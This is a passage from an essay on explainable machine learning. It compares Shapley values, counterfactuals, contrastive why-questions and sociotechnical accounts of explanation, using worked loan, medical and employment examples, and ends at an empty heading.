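To compute Shapley values, we start with the sound applicant and add the low income and the high debt one at a time. Whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a value of 0.5.

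One could also start from the refused applicant and correct one feature at a time. With a good income she would still have been refused because of her debt, and with little debt because of her income, so each feature gets 0. The counterfactual explanation is that both her income and her debt would have had to be different.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, discuss the same structure in the logical expression "1 OR 1". They consider it clearly wrong to conclude that both values are irrelevant. Their method starts from the result expected without knowing either value, which is 3/4 because three of the four possible combinations give 1. The two values share the remaining quarter, at 1/8 each. Two zeros would indeed be a poor account of what produced the refusal, but zero is the right answer for an applicant who wonders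 whether paying off her debt would have been enough. *Null importance* (2026) explains more generally that leaving one feature out measures what it adds when all the others are available, while a Shapley value averages what it adds over all subsets of the others.

The Shapley values can also hide whether the applicant needed to correct one problem or both. Suppose another lender refuses people only if they have both low income and high debt. The Shapley values are again 0.5 each, because whichever problem is added second triggers the refusal. The two lenders could therefore send out identical charts, even though correcting either problem would have been enough at this lender and the applicant would have had to correct both at the other.

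With rules like these, the baseline matters as well. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function*, a page in the software's documentation, uses an imaginary shipwreck in which everyone who is young or female survives. It explains the survival of one young boy against four comparison groups:

| The boy compared with | Credit for being young | Credit for being male |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on board | 0.385 | −0.145 |
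| Those who died | 1 | 0 |
| Those who survived | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Young women | 0 | 0 |

One could object that the boy's sex is irrelevant, because being young guarantees survival. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) takes a similar view of relevance, and proves that exact Shapley values can give importance to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to features that are relevant. Such a logical test of relevance could rule out some of the answers in the table, but it doesn't help divide the credit for the loan refusal, because low income and high debt each guarantee a refusal, and both are relevant.

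Anyone explaining a model must also choose which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises this issue for models that can report their result as log-odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision. The same issue arises with the lender's scoring formula. A person with the average values of those who just passed has an income of 8 and four years in the job, scores 32 and gets the loan. If only this person's income changed to the refused applicant's, the score would be 20. If only the job length changed to her two years, it would be 28. Either change is enough for a refusal, so income and job length each have a Shapley value of 0.5 for the decision. For the score, however, income accounts for three times as many points as job length.

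### Why the uniqueness theorem does not help

People who favour Shapley values often reply that these are the only values that satisfy certain fairness requirements. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the four classic ones. The players' shares must add up to the total. Two players who add the same amount to every group must get the same share, and a player who never adds anything must get zero. If two games are added together, each player's share must be the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all four requirements.

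The theorem requires a game, meaning a function v that assigns a value to every group of players. In a business partnership, v might be what each group of partners could earn without the rest, which one could at least try to find out. A model comes with no such function. It needs a value for every feature before it can produce an output, so somebody has to decide what "the output when only income is known" means.

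Sundararajan and Najmi list many ways in which researchers have decided this. Some retrain the model on each subset of features. Some average the model's output over people who share the known values, and others take the missing values from a baseline:

v(S) = f(x_S ; x′_{N∖S})

Here, S is the set of known features, which keep the applicant's values, and all other features take their values from the baseline x′. Each of these decisions creates a different game, and the theorem holds for each game separately. In the scoring formula example, it guarantees that the only fair division is 3 and 8 for one comparison group and 12 and 4 for the other, but it doesn't determine which group to use. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of games makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to trust any particular Shapley explanation.

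They also show that a natural-looking game can give credit to features the model ignores. Suppose v(S) is the model's average output over people in the training data who match the applicant on the features in S. If she is the only person in the data who earns exactly £40,137, revealing her income leaves only her own record, and the average becomes the model's output for her. If all her values are unique, the same happens with whichever feature is revealed first, so that feature gets all the credit. After averaging over the orders, every feature has the same share, including those the model ignores. Including people with similar values can avoid this, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

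Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the version with a baseline. They show that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of requirements. One of these is that if the model's output never falls as a feature's value rises, that feature's share must not fall either. Replacing this requirement with one about proportional shares leaves Integrated Gradients as the only method. For example, a model that cubes the sum of two features, with values 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, outputs 216. The version with a baseline assigns 170 to the first feature and 46 to the second, while Integrated Gradients assigns them 180 and 36.

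Shapley explanations can disagree even when they use the same game. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on the same credit model and the same refused applicant. The top three reasons in the first run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In the second run they were savings, the checking account and credit history. For one type of neural network on a larger credit dataset, the top reason differed in 43% of the pairs of runs they compared. The software usually estimates Shapley values from a random sample of people, 100 in these tests, so the result depends partly on chance.

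This is ordinary estimation error. A fixed game has exactly one set of Shapley values, and more computing helps estimates get closer to them. But stable estimates may describe a different game. Hwang and colleagues also tried a version of SHAP that replaces the data with a small set of typical cases. Its results varied much less between runs, but its top three features often differed from those calculated with all the data. They point out that the typical cases define a different game, so it would be wrong to treat the whole difference as error.

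### Models that explain themselves

If explaining black boxes involves so many choices, people could stop using them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models simple enough to understand directly, at least where decisions seriously affect someone's life. She says a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Even an explanation that nearly always gives the same outputs as the model may use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well depend only on features that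 correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

Rudin argues that simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the features are meaningful, as they are in most records about people. In data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

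Rudin's proposal avoids many of the problems that Bordt and colleagues raise. A model that everyone can read does not need to be approximated, so there is no neighbourhood to choose and no sampling error. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to such models, although they knew of no research on how the models fare when the parties have opposing interests.

Explaining an interpretable model's decision still requires choosing a baseline, however. The lender's formula in the first example is the kind of model Rudin recommends. The refused applicant can read it and check her score, but the weights of 3 and 2 don't settle whether income or job length was the main reason for the refusal. That depends on whom she compares herself with. Rawal and colleagues criticise benchmarks that treat a linear model's weights as the true explanation of every case, because everyone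 then gets the same explanation. By that standard, income would be the main reason even for someone with an average income who had just started the job.

The same problem arises in one of Rudin's own examples, a points system for predicting arrests. It adds a point for people released between the ages of 18 and 24 and subtracts one for people aged 40 or over. Being 22 therefore adds one point compared with being 30 and two compared with being 45.

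Rudin could answer that someone who has the whole formula does not need a main reason, since she can make any comparison she likes. This is an advantage, because the applicant rather than the lender can then choose the baseline. But a lender that must name one or two reasons in a letter still has to choose them somehow. Some questions also need more than the formula. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give the example of whether a readable model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once in use. They think that answering this requires fairness statistics as well as inspecting the model.

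### Several true answers

The most serious objection to the whole argument is that finding several true answers to different questions does not show that there is no truth. "Income cost her the most points compared with applicants who just passed" and "job length cost her the most points compared with all applicants" do not contradict each other, and anyone with the formula and the averages can check that both are true. Similarly, for the applicant with low income and high debt, it is true that neither correction alone would have helped, that both together would have, and that the Shapley division against a sound applicant is an equal split. The answers conflict only if they are all reported as "the importance of income", without the specific question each one answers.

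*The Explanation Game* (2019) applies this to the Shapley methods, arguing that they produce different attributions because each contrasts the case with a different reference group. It recommends that the person who wants the explanation choose the group deliberately.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, who made the 2022 argument with a fourth co-author, have come close to this view. They now describe explanations as statistics of functions. SHAP values reduce a complicated function to a few numbers, much as a mean reduces many incomes to one. The mean and the median of the same incomes can be far apart, but economists don't conclude that there is no truth about incomes, and it would make no sense to test which of the two is correct. Economists use whichever one answers their question, and they know what each leaves out.

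If this is right, the conclusion of the 2022 paper needs to be narrower. Its demonstrations show that "Why was I refused?" has no unique answer when the comparison and the purpose are left open, but not that a fully specified question lacks one. The narrower conclusion still matters to the applicant, who usually asks the question without specifying either. Whoever writes the explanation then chooses them for her, because the model and the data don't determine them.

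Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg also point out a limit to the comparison with statistics. People know what a median is for, but it is unclear what question many explanation methods answer, which was also Haufe and colleagues' complaint about LIME. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg contrast this with the theory of computation, where several mathematicians independently tried to define computability. Their definitions looked very different but turned out to be equivalent, which was a good reason to think they had captured a single idea. Attempts to define feature importance have instead produced methods that explain the same prediction so differently that they cannot all have captured the same idea.

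## The case that truth depends on the question asked

The third position is that an explanation can be true or false only as an answer to a particular question. People who ask "Why did the lender refuse her?" may be asking different questions with the same words. Philosophers developed this idea for explanations in science and everyday life decades before anyone applied it to machine-learning models.

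### Why-questions and their contrasts

Van Fraassen defines an explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980) as an answer to a why-question. One of his examples is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" With the stress on "apple", the question is why he didn't choose another fruit. With the stress on "eat", it is why he didn't hand the apple back to Eve. "He was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but not to the first.

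A why-question therefore has three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact to be explained. X is the contrast class, made up of the topic and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, the sort of reason the person asking wants. Suppose a father asks his son why the porch light is on. Normally he wants an answer like "we are expecting company." If they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit, he wants an answer about the switch.

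People rarely state X and R, and the fact being explained doesn't determine them. Van Fraassen borrows Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a death on the road. A physician explains it by a haemorrhage, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by a defective brake and a town planner by the tall shrubs at the bend. These answers can all be right, but they don't combine into a single answer, because the planner takes the brakes as given and asks what better visibility would have changed, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. An all-knowing being would have the information to answer any question, but it would have no explanation until it took an interest in some contrast. Van Fraassen does limit the role of context, which can select only from the factors that science counts as relevant.

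Alan Garfinkel made the same point in 1981 with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. The story is apocryphal, according to the Evolving Thoughts blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*. In it, a priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why he robbed anything at all, but Sutton explained why he preferred banks to other targets.

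Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses a famine in India. A peasant blames drought, while an international health official blames the government's failure to store food. The drought explains why the famine came this year and not in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India and not other countries. Lipton thinks a contrast also makes a vague question answerable. Asking why something happened often means asking what would have been different beforehand if it had not happened, and usually too many things could have been different. A contrast specifies one alternative and holds constant whatever the two cases share. If a car belches black smoke, a full list of causes would include many that the engine needs to run, so a mechanic does better to ask why the car is smoking instead of running normally.

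### One refusal, three questions

Suppose a lender uses the formula

score = income − existing debt − amount requested

with everything in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant earns 40, owes 15 and asks for 20. Her score is 5, so the lender refuses her. The table compares this refusal with three other cases.

| Why did the lender refuse her, when it… | Score in the other case | What made the difference |
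|---|---|---|
| approved a colleague today? | 40 − 5 − 20 = 15 | Her debt, which is 15 and not 5 |
| approved the same application from her in March? | 40 − 15 − 20 = 5, with a threshold of 5 | The lender has raised its threshold |
| would have approved a smaller loan? | 40 − 15 − 15 = 10 | The amount she asked for |

Each question has its own definite answer, which anyone with the records can check. Her debt cannot explain why she failed today after passing in March, because she owed the same amount both times. She and her colleague faced the same threshold, so it cannot explain why he or she did better. The formula uses her income, but income is in none of the answers because it is the same in every comparison. The threshold explains the change since March, but a feature attribution would omit it because it is not a feature.

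Philosophers agree that some answers to such a question fail, but they disagree about what an answer must do. David Lewis proposed that it should cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative, had the alternative happened. Lipton objects that this rule allows too many answers. Suppose Smith has paresis, a disease that develops from untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis would never have given Jones paresis, so by Lewis's rule it explains why Smith and not Jones has paresis, even if Jones has syphilis too. By the same rule, the lender could cite the applicant's debt even if her colleague owed just as much. Lipton instead requires the answer to cite a cause in one case that has no counterpart in the other.

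The three comparisons are unusually simple, however, because each differs from the refusal in one respect. Lipton concedes that real cases seldom do. Suppose that the colleague earned 45 and owed 10, and so scored 15. The applicant would have scored 10 and got the loan with either his income and her own debt or his debt and her own income. It is useful for her to know that either change would have been enough. Naming the comparison makes the question more definite, but here it does not determine how much of the refusal was due to income and how much to debt. That still requires a rule for dividing credit, as it did for the applicant with low income and high debt.

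### What people ask for and what software gives them

These ideas reached explainable AI largely through a 2017 review by Tim Miller, who collected research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues summarise three of his findings. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, especially when an event seems abnormal or breaks a norm. They expect one or two causes, not the whole chain. And they explain in conversation, adapting to what the listener already believes. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) takes a fourth finding from the same review, that statistical generalisations alone leave people unsatisfied.

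This evidence shows that a bare "why" question usually implies an unstated contrast, which an explainer can miss. But the evidence is about plausibility, so it does not show that truth depends on the question.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that most explainability research does not produce everyday explanations, which answer a question somebody has asked. They compare the simplified models built by LIME and similar methods to a "do it yourself kit" that an expert can use to answer her own what-if questions. These models also depend on a contrast, but it is hidden among the technical settings. To measure what a salary contributed to a loan decision, the software has to replace it with another salary, and it is unclear which one to use. When a photograph is compared with a plain grey image, grey pixels seem to have no effect. When it is compared with a blurred copy, the model seems to rely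 only on fine texture and ignore colour. In van Fraassen's terms, the programmer has chosen the contrast class, and the person reading the results may not know this.

Counterfactual explanations make their contrast explicit, and a computer can calculate them exactly. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that these explanations may still be irrelevant, because the altered case the computer finds may not be one the person cares about.

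People sometimes misunderstand each other about what is being explained. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The first question is about the model and the second is about the world, so a feature that correlates with financial trouble without causing it could answer the first but not the second.

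### A standard for each kind of explanation

If there are many legitimate questions, there should be many standards for judging answers. Yao divides explanations into four types, by whether they concern a mechanism or its social setting and whether they are particular or general. The questions in the last column apply the four types to the refused loan.

| Type | Aim | A question of this type |
|---|---|---|
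| Diagnostic (mechanism, particular) | To expose the model's inner workings | Which steps in the calculation produced this score? |
| Explication (social, particular) | To make an output understandable | How can a clerk make this score clear to her? |
| Expectation (mechanism, general) | To find stable patterns in the model's behaviour | Does the model usually refuse people with this much debt? |
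| Role (social, general) | To justify using the model in its social setting | Why does the lender let a model make these decisions? |

Yao's test of success comes from a theory that treats causes as things people can manipulate. By this test, an explanation is good if it identifies where someone could intervene to get the change they want. An explanation of why a network labels a picture as it does can cite the parts of the picture the network relies on, or the mix of labels in the dataset. Citing the parts of the picture helps someone who wants different outputs for similar pictures, while citing the mix of labels helps someone who wants to change how the network classifies by changing the data.

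A weakness of this scheme is that an explication could meet its own standard, making things clear to the applicant, while misdescribing the model. Yao treats accuracy and understanding as separate criteria and thinks people should demand accuracy as well. If Yao is right, the four types do not have wholly separate standards, because all of them must be accurate.

In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) call "true explanations" an illusion. They are mainly concerned with medical images, where researchers score an explanation by its overlap with a region that an expert has marked, such as a tumour. They object that for some problems nobody can construct such a standard, that a mismatch may reveal a fault in the model rather than in the explanation, and that several explanations may be equally valid. The second objection is a good reason not to use the expert's region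 as the standard, but it assumes that there is a fact about which region the model used. Biecek and Samek also accept ground truth in highly controlled settings. Their arguments count against a single true explanation for every purpose, but they don't rule out that explanations can be true.

Biecek and Samek divide the field into two cultures. RED explanations, for research, exploration and debugging, are for developers and should be faithful to the model and data. BLUE explanations, for responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics, are for customers and patients and should be simple and easy to understand. The division is useful in practice, because a chart that helps an engineer find a fault can be worthless to a patient. Biecek and Samek also reasonably complain that reviewers demand user studies even for tools that no ordinary user will see. But they list faithfulness as a desired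 quality only for RED explanations. A refused applicant needs it at least as much as an engineer does, because the engineer can test a suspicious explanation on the model and the applicant usually can't.

Bordt and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on explanations as applied statistics, give the dependence on a question a mathematical form. They write an explanation method as a function

F(f, D, x)

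of the model f, a probability distribution D and the case x. For SHAP, D supplies the comparison group, so a SHAP value without its D is an incomplete statement.

They also require that a method have an interpretation, meaning that it formalises an intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear. They think counterfactual explanations pass this test and feature attributions fail it. When a method has no interpretation, people supply their own, for instance by assuming that a model is fair if a protected feature such as sex has an attribution of zero. People can still misread a method that has a clear interpretation. Scientists often take the p-value, for example, to be the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

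The pluralists disagree with one another on this point. Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations to become more like human conversation, so that people can question and contest decisions. Bordt and colleagues consider the resemblance to human explanation superficial and expect most methods, like statistics, to be useful mainly to people with training, though they make an exception for counterfactuals.

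### Whether the view collapses into the first position

If every complete question has an answer that anyone can check, this view may seem to be the first position with the added step of specifying the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* offers a way to test whether the two differ. Traditional theories are easily compatible with the idea that people's interests determine what they want explained. They would face a problem only if interests also determined whether a given statement explains it, even after someone had fully specified what needs explaining.

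The loan example supports only the harmless claim. Once the applicant has asked about March, the higher threshold is the answer whatever her interests are. To that extent the view collapses, and Haufe and colleagues, who tie correctness to use, would have little to object to. Still, the model does not determine which question to ask, so the first position is incomplete if it looks for the true explanation in the function alone.

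A true answer may also be a poor one. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) ranks answers by how probable they are, how far they favour the fact being explained over its alternatives, and whether a better answer makes them irrelevant. In an example from Nancy Cartwright, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, so being a woman seems to explain why it rejected Janet. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants. Once we know that Janet applied to history, knowing her sex doesn't change our estimate of her chances. The probabilities are facts, but van Fraassen accepts that context also determines which background knowledge to use when calculating them, and he has no formula for weighing his criteria against each other. So once the question is fixed, the facts determine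 which answers are true but only partly determine how those answers rank.

### Bad questions and false answers

A question can be faulty. A why-question, as van Fraassen defines it, presupposes that its topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that at least one relevant reason is true. If the lender refused the colleague too, nobody can explain why it treated him better, and the right response is to correct the question. Asking whether low income or high debt was the sole obstacle to approval also calls for correction when each was enough for a refusal. Attribution software, however, returns a number for every feature whether or not the question makes sense.

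A more serious worry is that if we are free to choose the question, any answer can count as an explanation. Kitcher and Salmon argued in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no real limits on the relevance relation. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules this relation out. Kitcher and Salmon answer that if he adds constraints strong enough to avoid "anything goes", he must accept that explanatory power is an objective virtue of theories beyond their fit with what we observe, which he denies.

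The problem is less severe for models, because people with access can run experiments on them. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" although the credit model does not use it. The claim that the model used it is false for every contrast, audience and purpose. The pluralists' best reply to the charge that their view accepts any explanation is that changing the question can change whether a true statement is relevant but cannot make a false statement true.

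The reply works only if the explanation makes a definite claim. The credit SHAP gave to BMI in the mortality model, for example, was wrong as a description of the model but defensible as a description of the data. Defenders of a method can exploit this by waiting until an explanation fails and then saying that it answered a different question. To prevent that, whoever produces the explanation has to state the question in advance.

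Even then, a true answer to a clearly stated question can mislead. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that truthfully tells a woman she would have got a loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller request. The bank deliberately does not tell her that being a man would also have changed the decision.

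## The case that institutions and communities settle what counts

The bank told a refused applicant about her income, her years in the job and the size of her request, but not about her sex. Everything it said was true, but it wronged her by leaving out a fact that a lender owes a refused applicant. On the sociotechnical view, duties like this set the standards for explanations. One person gives an explanation to another, each in a role, and the practice they share, such as lending or medicine, determines what a good explanation has to contain.

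Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, distinguish four roles. Developers want to find faults in a model and improve it. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, use its outputs to make decisions. Validators, such as auditors, check whether the model is fair and complies with regulations. Subjects, such as patients and customers, want to understand a decision or contest it. One person can have several roles, and a developer who starts auditing a model needs different information. Dhar and colleagues add that explaining is not ethically neutral, because it involves deciding who gets to understand a system and who has to answer for it.

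Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, base this view on the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described modern society as separate systems of communication, each with its own criteria. Law sorts events into legal and illegal, while science sorts claims into true and false, so the same event means something different in each. By their account, an explanation succeeds if its recipients can accept or reject it with enough confidence for their situation. This is a reasonable account of successful communication, but it can't be the whole standard for explanations, since people can confidently accept a false one.

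Someone can hold the sociotechnical view and still accept that there are facts about models. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (2020), a paper on software that moderates online communities, cites the view that causal explanation is primarily a form of social interaction. It also holds that explaining an AI system means telling people what caused a particular outcome.

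### Bicycles and early agreement

Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, argue that the field doesn't need a single definition of explainability. They rely on the social construction of technology, a theory of how people give technologies their shape and function. The theory has three main concepts. Relevant social groups are the people who develop a technology or are affected by it. Interpretive flexibility is the idea that the same technology can mean different things to different groups. Closure is when one interpretation becomes the norm and the others die out.

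Their example is the bicycle. The first bicycles had no brakes because the young men who rode them wanted the thrill of danger. Bicycles with two equal wheels eventually replaced the penny-farthing, which had a huge front wheel and a small back one. They argue that explainability is still at the penny-farthing stage. Researchers who build question-answering systems often treat an explanation as text that justifies the answer, whereas researchers who work on images may use a map of the pixels that mattered. The two groups also test their explanations differently. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) gives a more general reason to expect such differences, which is that group membership affects what people consider relevant.

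Ehsan and Riedl think that settling the question too early would do harm. Much of the early work assumed that developers and data scientists would read the explanations. If the field had adopted a definition then, they argue, it would have left no room for later research on people without technical training.

Moshkovitz and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and call the lack of definitions the field's main open challenge. The two sides are closer than they seem, however, because Ehsan and Riedl want every paper to state whom an explanation is for, what those people need and why the chosen notion of explainability meets that need. That amounts to asking for a definition in each paper, though the definitions may differ. But their proposal does not require that some experiment could show the resulting claims to be wrong.

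The bicycle comparison is also limited, because riders, families and mechanics could settle whether bicycles should have brakes, but they could not make a faulty brake work by agreeing that it did.

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, apply the same theory to generative AI and discuss a long-standing criticism that its early versions treated all social groups as equals, although some have far more influence over which interpretation wins. With generative AI, developers and technology companies have much of that influence, which fits the paper's survey of 400 people, where 53% of builders but only 28% of end-users said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well. Smith, Chopra and colleagues also doubt that closure will come at all, because people use the same generative model for medicine, teaching, art and office work, while a bicycle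 has a fairly narrow range of uses.

### Against a gold standard for feature importance

In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) use feminist epistemology to criticise the search for one best method. This branch of philosophy studies how people's social positions affect what they know. Its proponents reject the idea that anyone can see the world from no particular position, and some argue that people with little power can give more accurate accounts of the world than those in charge.

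Papers on feature attribution often call a mathematical property "desirable" without saying who desires it or for what purpose. One such property is that the features' shares add up to the total effect. Hancox-Li and Kumar point out that this fits linear models with independent features, where each share is the effect of changing that feature alone. People who read the shares that way for other models will be misled. For example, the applicant with both low income and high debt had two equal shares of 0.5, although correcting either problem alone would have changed nothing. Even in game theory, textbook authors described some of the requirements behind Shapley values as "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent".

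Hancox-Li and Kumar also trace how one notion of importance became standard. The statistician Leo Breiman proposed that a variable is important if deleting it seriously reduces a model's accuracy. He never gave this a satisfactory theoretical definition, but methods based on it spread, partly because they require little computation and are easy to explain. Hancox-Li and Kumar suggest that the field might have developed differently if Breiman's critics had prevailed. This history shows that the choice was not inevitable, but not that it was wrong, since a measure with accidental origins can still suit its purpose.

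Chen and colleagues concluded from their loan-default test that the "true to the model" version of SHAP is best for most applications. Hancox-Li and Kumar object that the test altered features separately, whereas real applicants can rarely change one feature without changing others.

This matters in the case of the lender that counts income three times and years in the job twice, and requires a score of 31. If the refused applicant earned £90,000 instead of £40,000 and nothing else changed, she would score 3 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 31 and get the loan. But if she can only earn that much by moving to a new employer, her two years in the job fall to zero, her score is 27, and the lender refuses her again. The statement about her income was true of the model but would have been bad advice. Chen and colleagues were therefore right about which version describes the model better, but less justified in assuming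 that this is what most people need from an explanation.

Hancox-Li and Kumar recommend testing explanations with people who have real problems to solve, especially people whom algorithms have harmed. They also suggest showing several explanations side by side so that the differences are visible. One reason is that an earlier study found that many data scientists trusted SHAP's charts but couldn't describe what they showed. Another is that a method can do well for one purpose and badly for another. One user study found that SHAP was little help to data scientists looking for obvious problems in their data, while another found that its explanations matched human intuition well.

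They go further and advise using benchmarks with extreme caution or not at all. This seems too strong. A benchmark cannot identify the best method for every audience, but it can show that a method's output has little to do with the model. Such a method is useless to both customers and data scientists.

### When the model is only part of the answer

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that some outputs cannot be understood without looking at society. They borrow an example from Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. Saying that she wrote an original and thoughtful paper does not adequately explain her grade, because several students could have done that and only one could get an A. Mary got it because she wrote the best paper in a class where the teacher had limited As to one.

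Their main example is an algorithm that many US hospitals used to decide which patients should get scarce extra care. Researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm therefore predicted lower costs for them, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to qualify for the same help.

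A feature attribution for one of these patients would probably show that low past costs had reduced the score. That would be true, but a reader might conclude that the patient was fairly healthy. They would need to know why the costs were low to see the mistake. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the low costs to a long history of exclusion, poor access to care and too little investment in health care for Black communities. They call an explanation that includes such facts socio-structural.

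The example shows that facts about the model are not enough. Attribution methods divide credit among a model's inputs, so they miss the decision to predict costs instead of illness, which is the most important part of why equally sick patients got different scores. But the example doesn't show that communities decide what is true. The $1,800 gap is a measurement, and the historical account of its causes could be wrong.

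Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that such explanations are not always useful and that producing them takes sociological knowledge that many developers lack. It can also be hard to know what to do with one. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) discusses an algorithm that the Austrian public employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. Being a woman lowered the predicted chance. People with a chance of at least 66% were to get no support because they could manage alone, and neither were people below 25%, because they seemed unlikely to succeed.

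Suppose a job seeker learns from a true explanation that being a woman lowered her score. If the data misrepresent women's chances, the system is faulty and she may have a legal claim. If the data are accurate, they reflect an injustice in the labour market that fixing the algorithm won't remove, although the employment service could still stop using the score to withhold support. The explanation is true in both cases, but the appropriate response differs, and she can't tell from the model alone which case she is in.

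### What a doctor needs to know

Doctors have a different problem, deciding whether to rely on a system at all. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that doctors need an institutional explanation, an account of what the people behind a system wanted it to do, how they tested it, where it is likely to fail and how they will keep checking it. They compare the usual technical explanations to the consent form before an operation. Patients accept the form because they already trust medicine, with its long training, certification and oversight, rather than trusting the surgeon because of the form.

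Their main example is a neural network that predicted which patients would die of pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Doctors know that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they thought the prediction was a mistake and largely ignored the system. But the prediction matched the network's records, in which patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals had treated them sooner and more intensively.

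Theunissen and Browning doubt that a feature attribution would have helped. It would have identified asthma as the main reason for the low risk, which was what the doctors found unbelievable. It could not have identified intensive treatment, because that consisted of many small measures, not a single feature. The doctors needed to know that each prediction assumed the care such a patient normally gets. Engineers and doctors could only have worked this out together, since the engineers knew what the network was predicting and the doctors knew how hospitals treat asthma.

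An institutional explanation can also become inadequate even if the model doesn't change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the company Epic to predict which patients would rapidly get worse, although nobody had tested it independently. With so little known about the disease, this was arguably as reasonable as the alternatives. Eight months later, the virus and the patients had changed and doctors knew much more, so Theunissen and Browning think the original reasons for relying on the algorithm were no longer adequate without a new test.

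They also claim that medical professionals find technical explanations useful only once they regard the system as institutionally reliable. This is less convincing, because people who distrust an institution have the most reason to want an explanation they can check for themselves. An institutional explanation may also be false, for instance if a company describes audits it never carried out.

### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

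Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, propose giving up on explanations of complex models and asking for justifications instead. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In one of their examples, John gives blood because he wants to know whether he has an infection and finds donating easier than going to his doctor. This explains his action but doesn't justify it, because donating puts other people at risk and a test at the doctor's would not.

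They think LIME and SHAP are meant to give motivating reasons but don't, because both methods only approximate the model after the fact. A justification is meant to give only normative reasons. Suppose an algorithm puts a patient called Tom near the bottom of the queue for a kidney. He could not learn from a list of feature weights whether this was fair. A justification would cover how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how his case compares with others. It might also rule out some considerations, such as race or religion.

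Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal court. The appeal judge examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what was going on in the trial judge's mind, and more than one line of reasoning can support the same verdict. Understanding a process doesn't guarantee trust in it. They imagine a fully transparent queue for organ transplants that penalises people who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

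The comparison with the court has an important exception, which they mention in a footnote. If the trial judge took a bribe, her real motive does matter. Discrimination is similar. Suppose a model refuses a woman a loan because of her sex, and the bank cites her high debt. That may be a good reason to refuse a loan, but if the bank lends to men with the same debt, it has not told her why she was refused.

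Babic and colleagues have a partial answer, because they want justifications to cover the overall pattern of decisions as well as individual ones. Comparing men and women with equal debt would reveal the problem without anyone looking inside the model. But such a comparison tests what the model does, and a justification that omits it can sound reasonable while the model discriminates.

### How two explanations can both be justified

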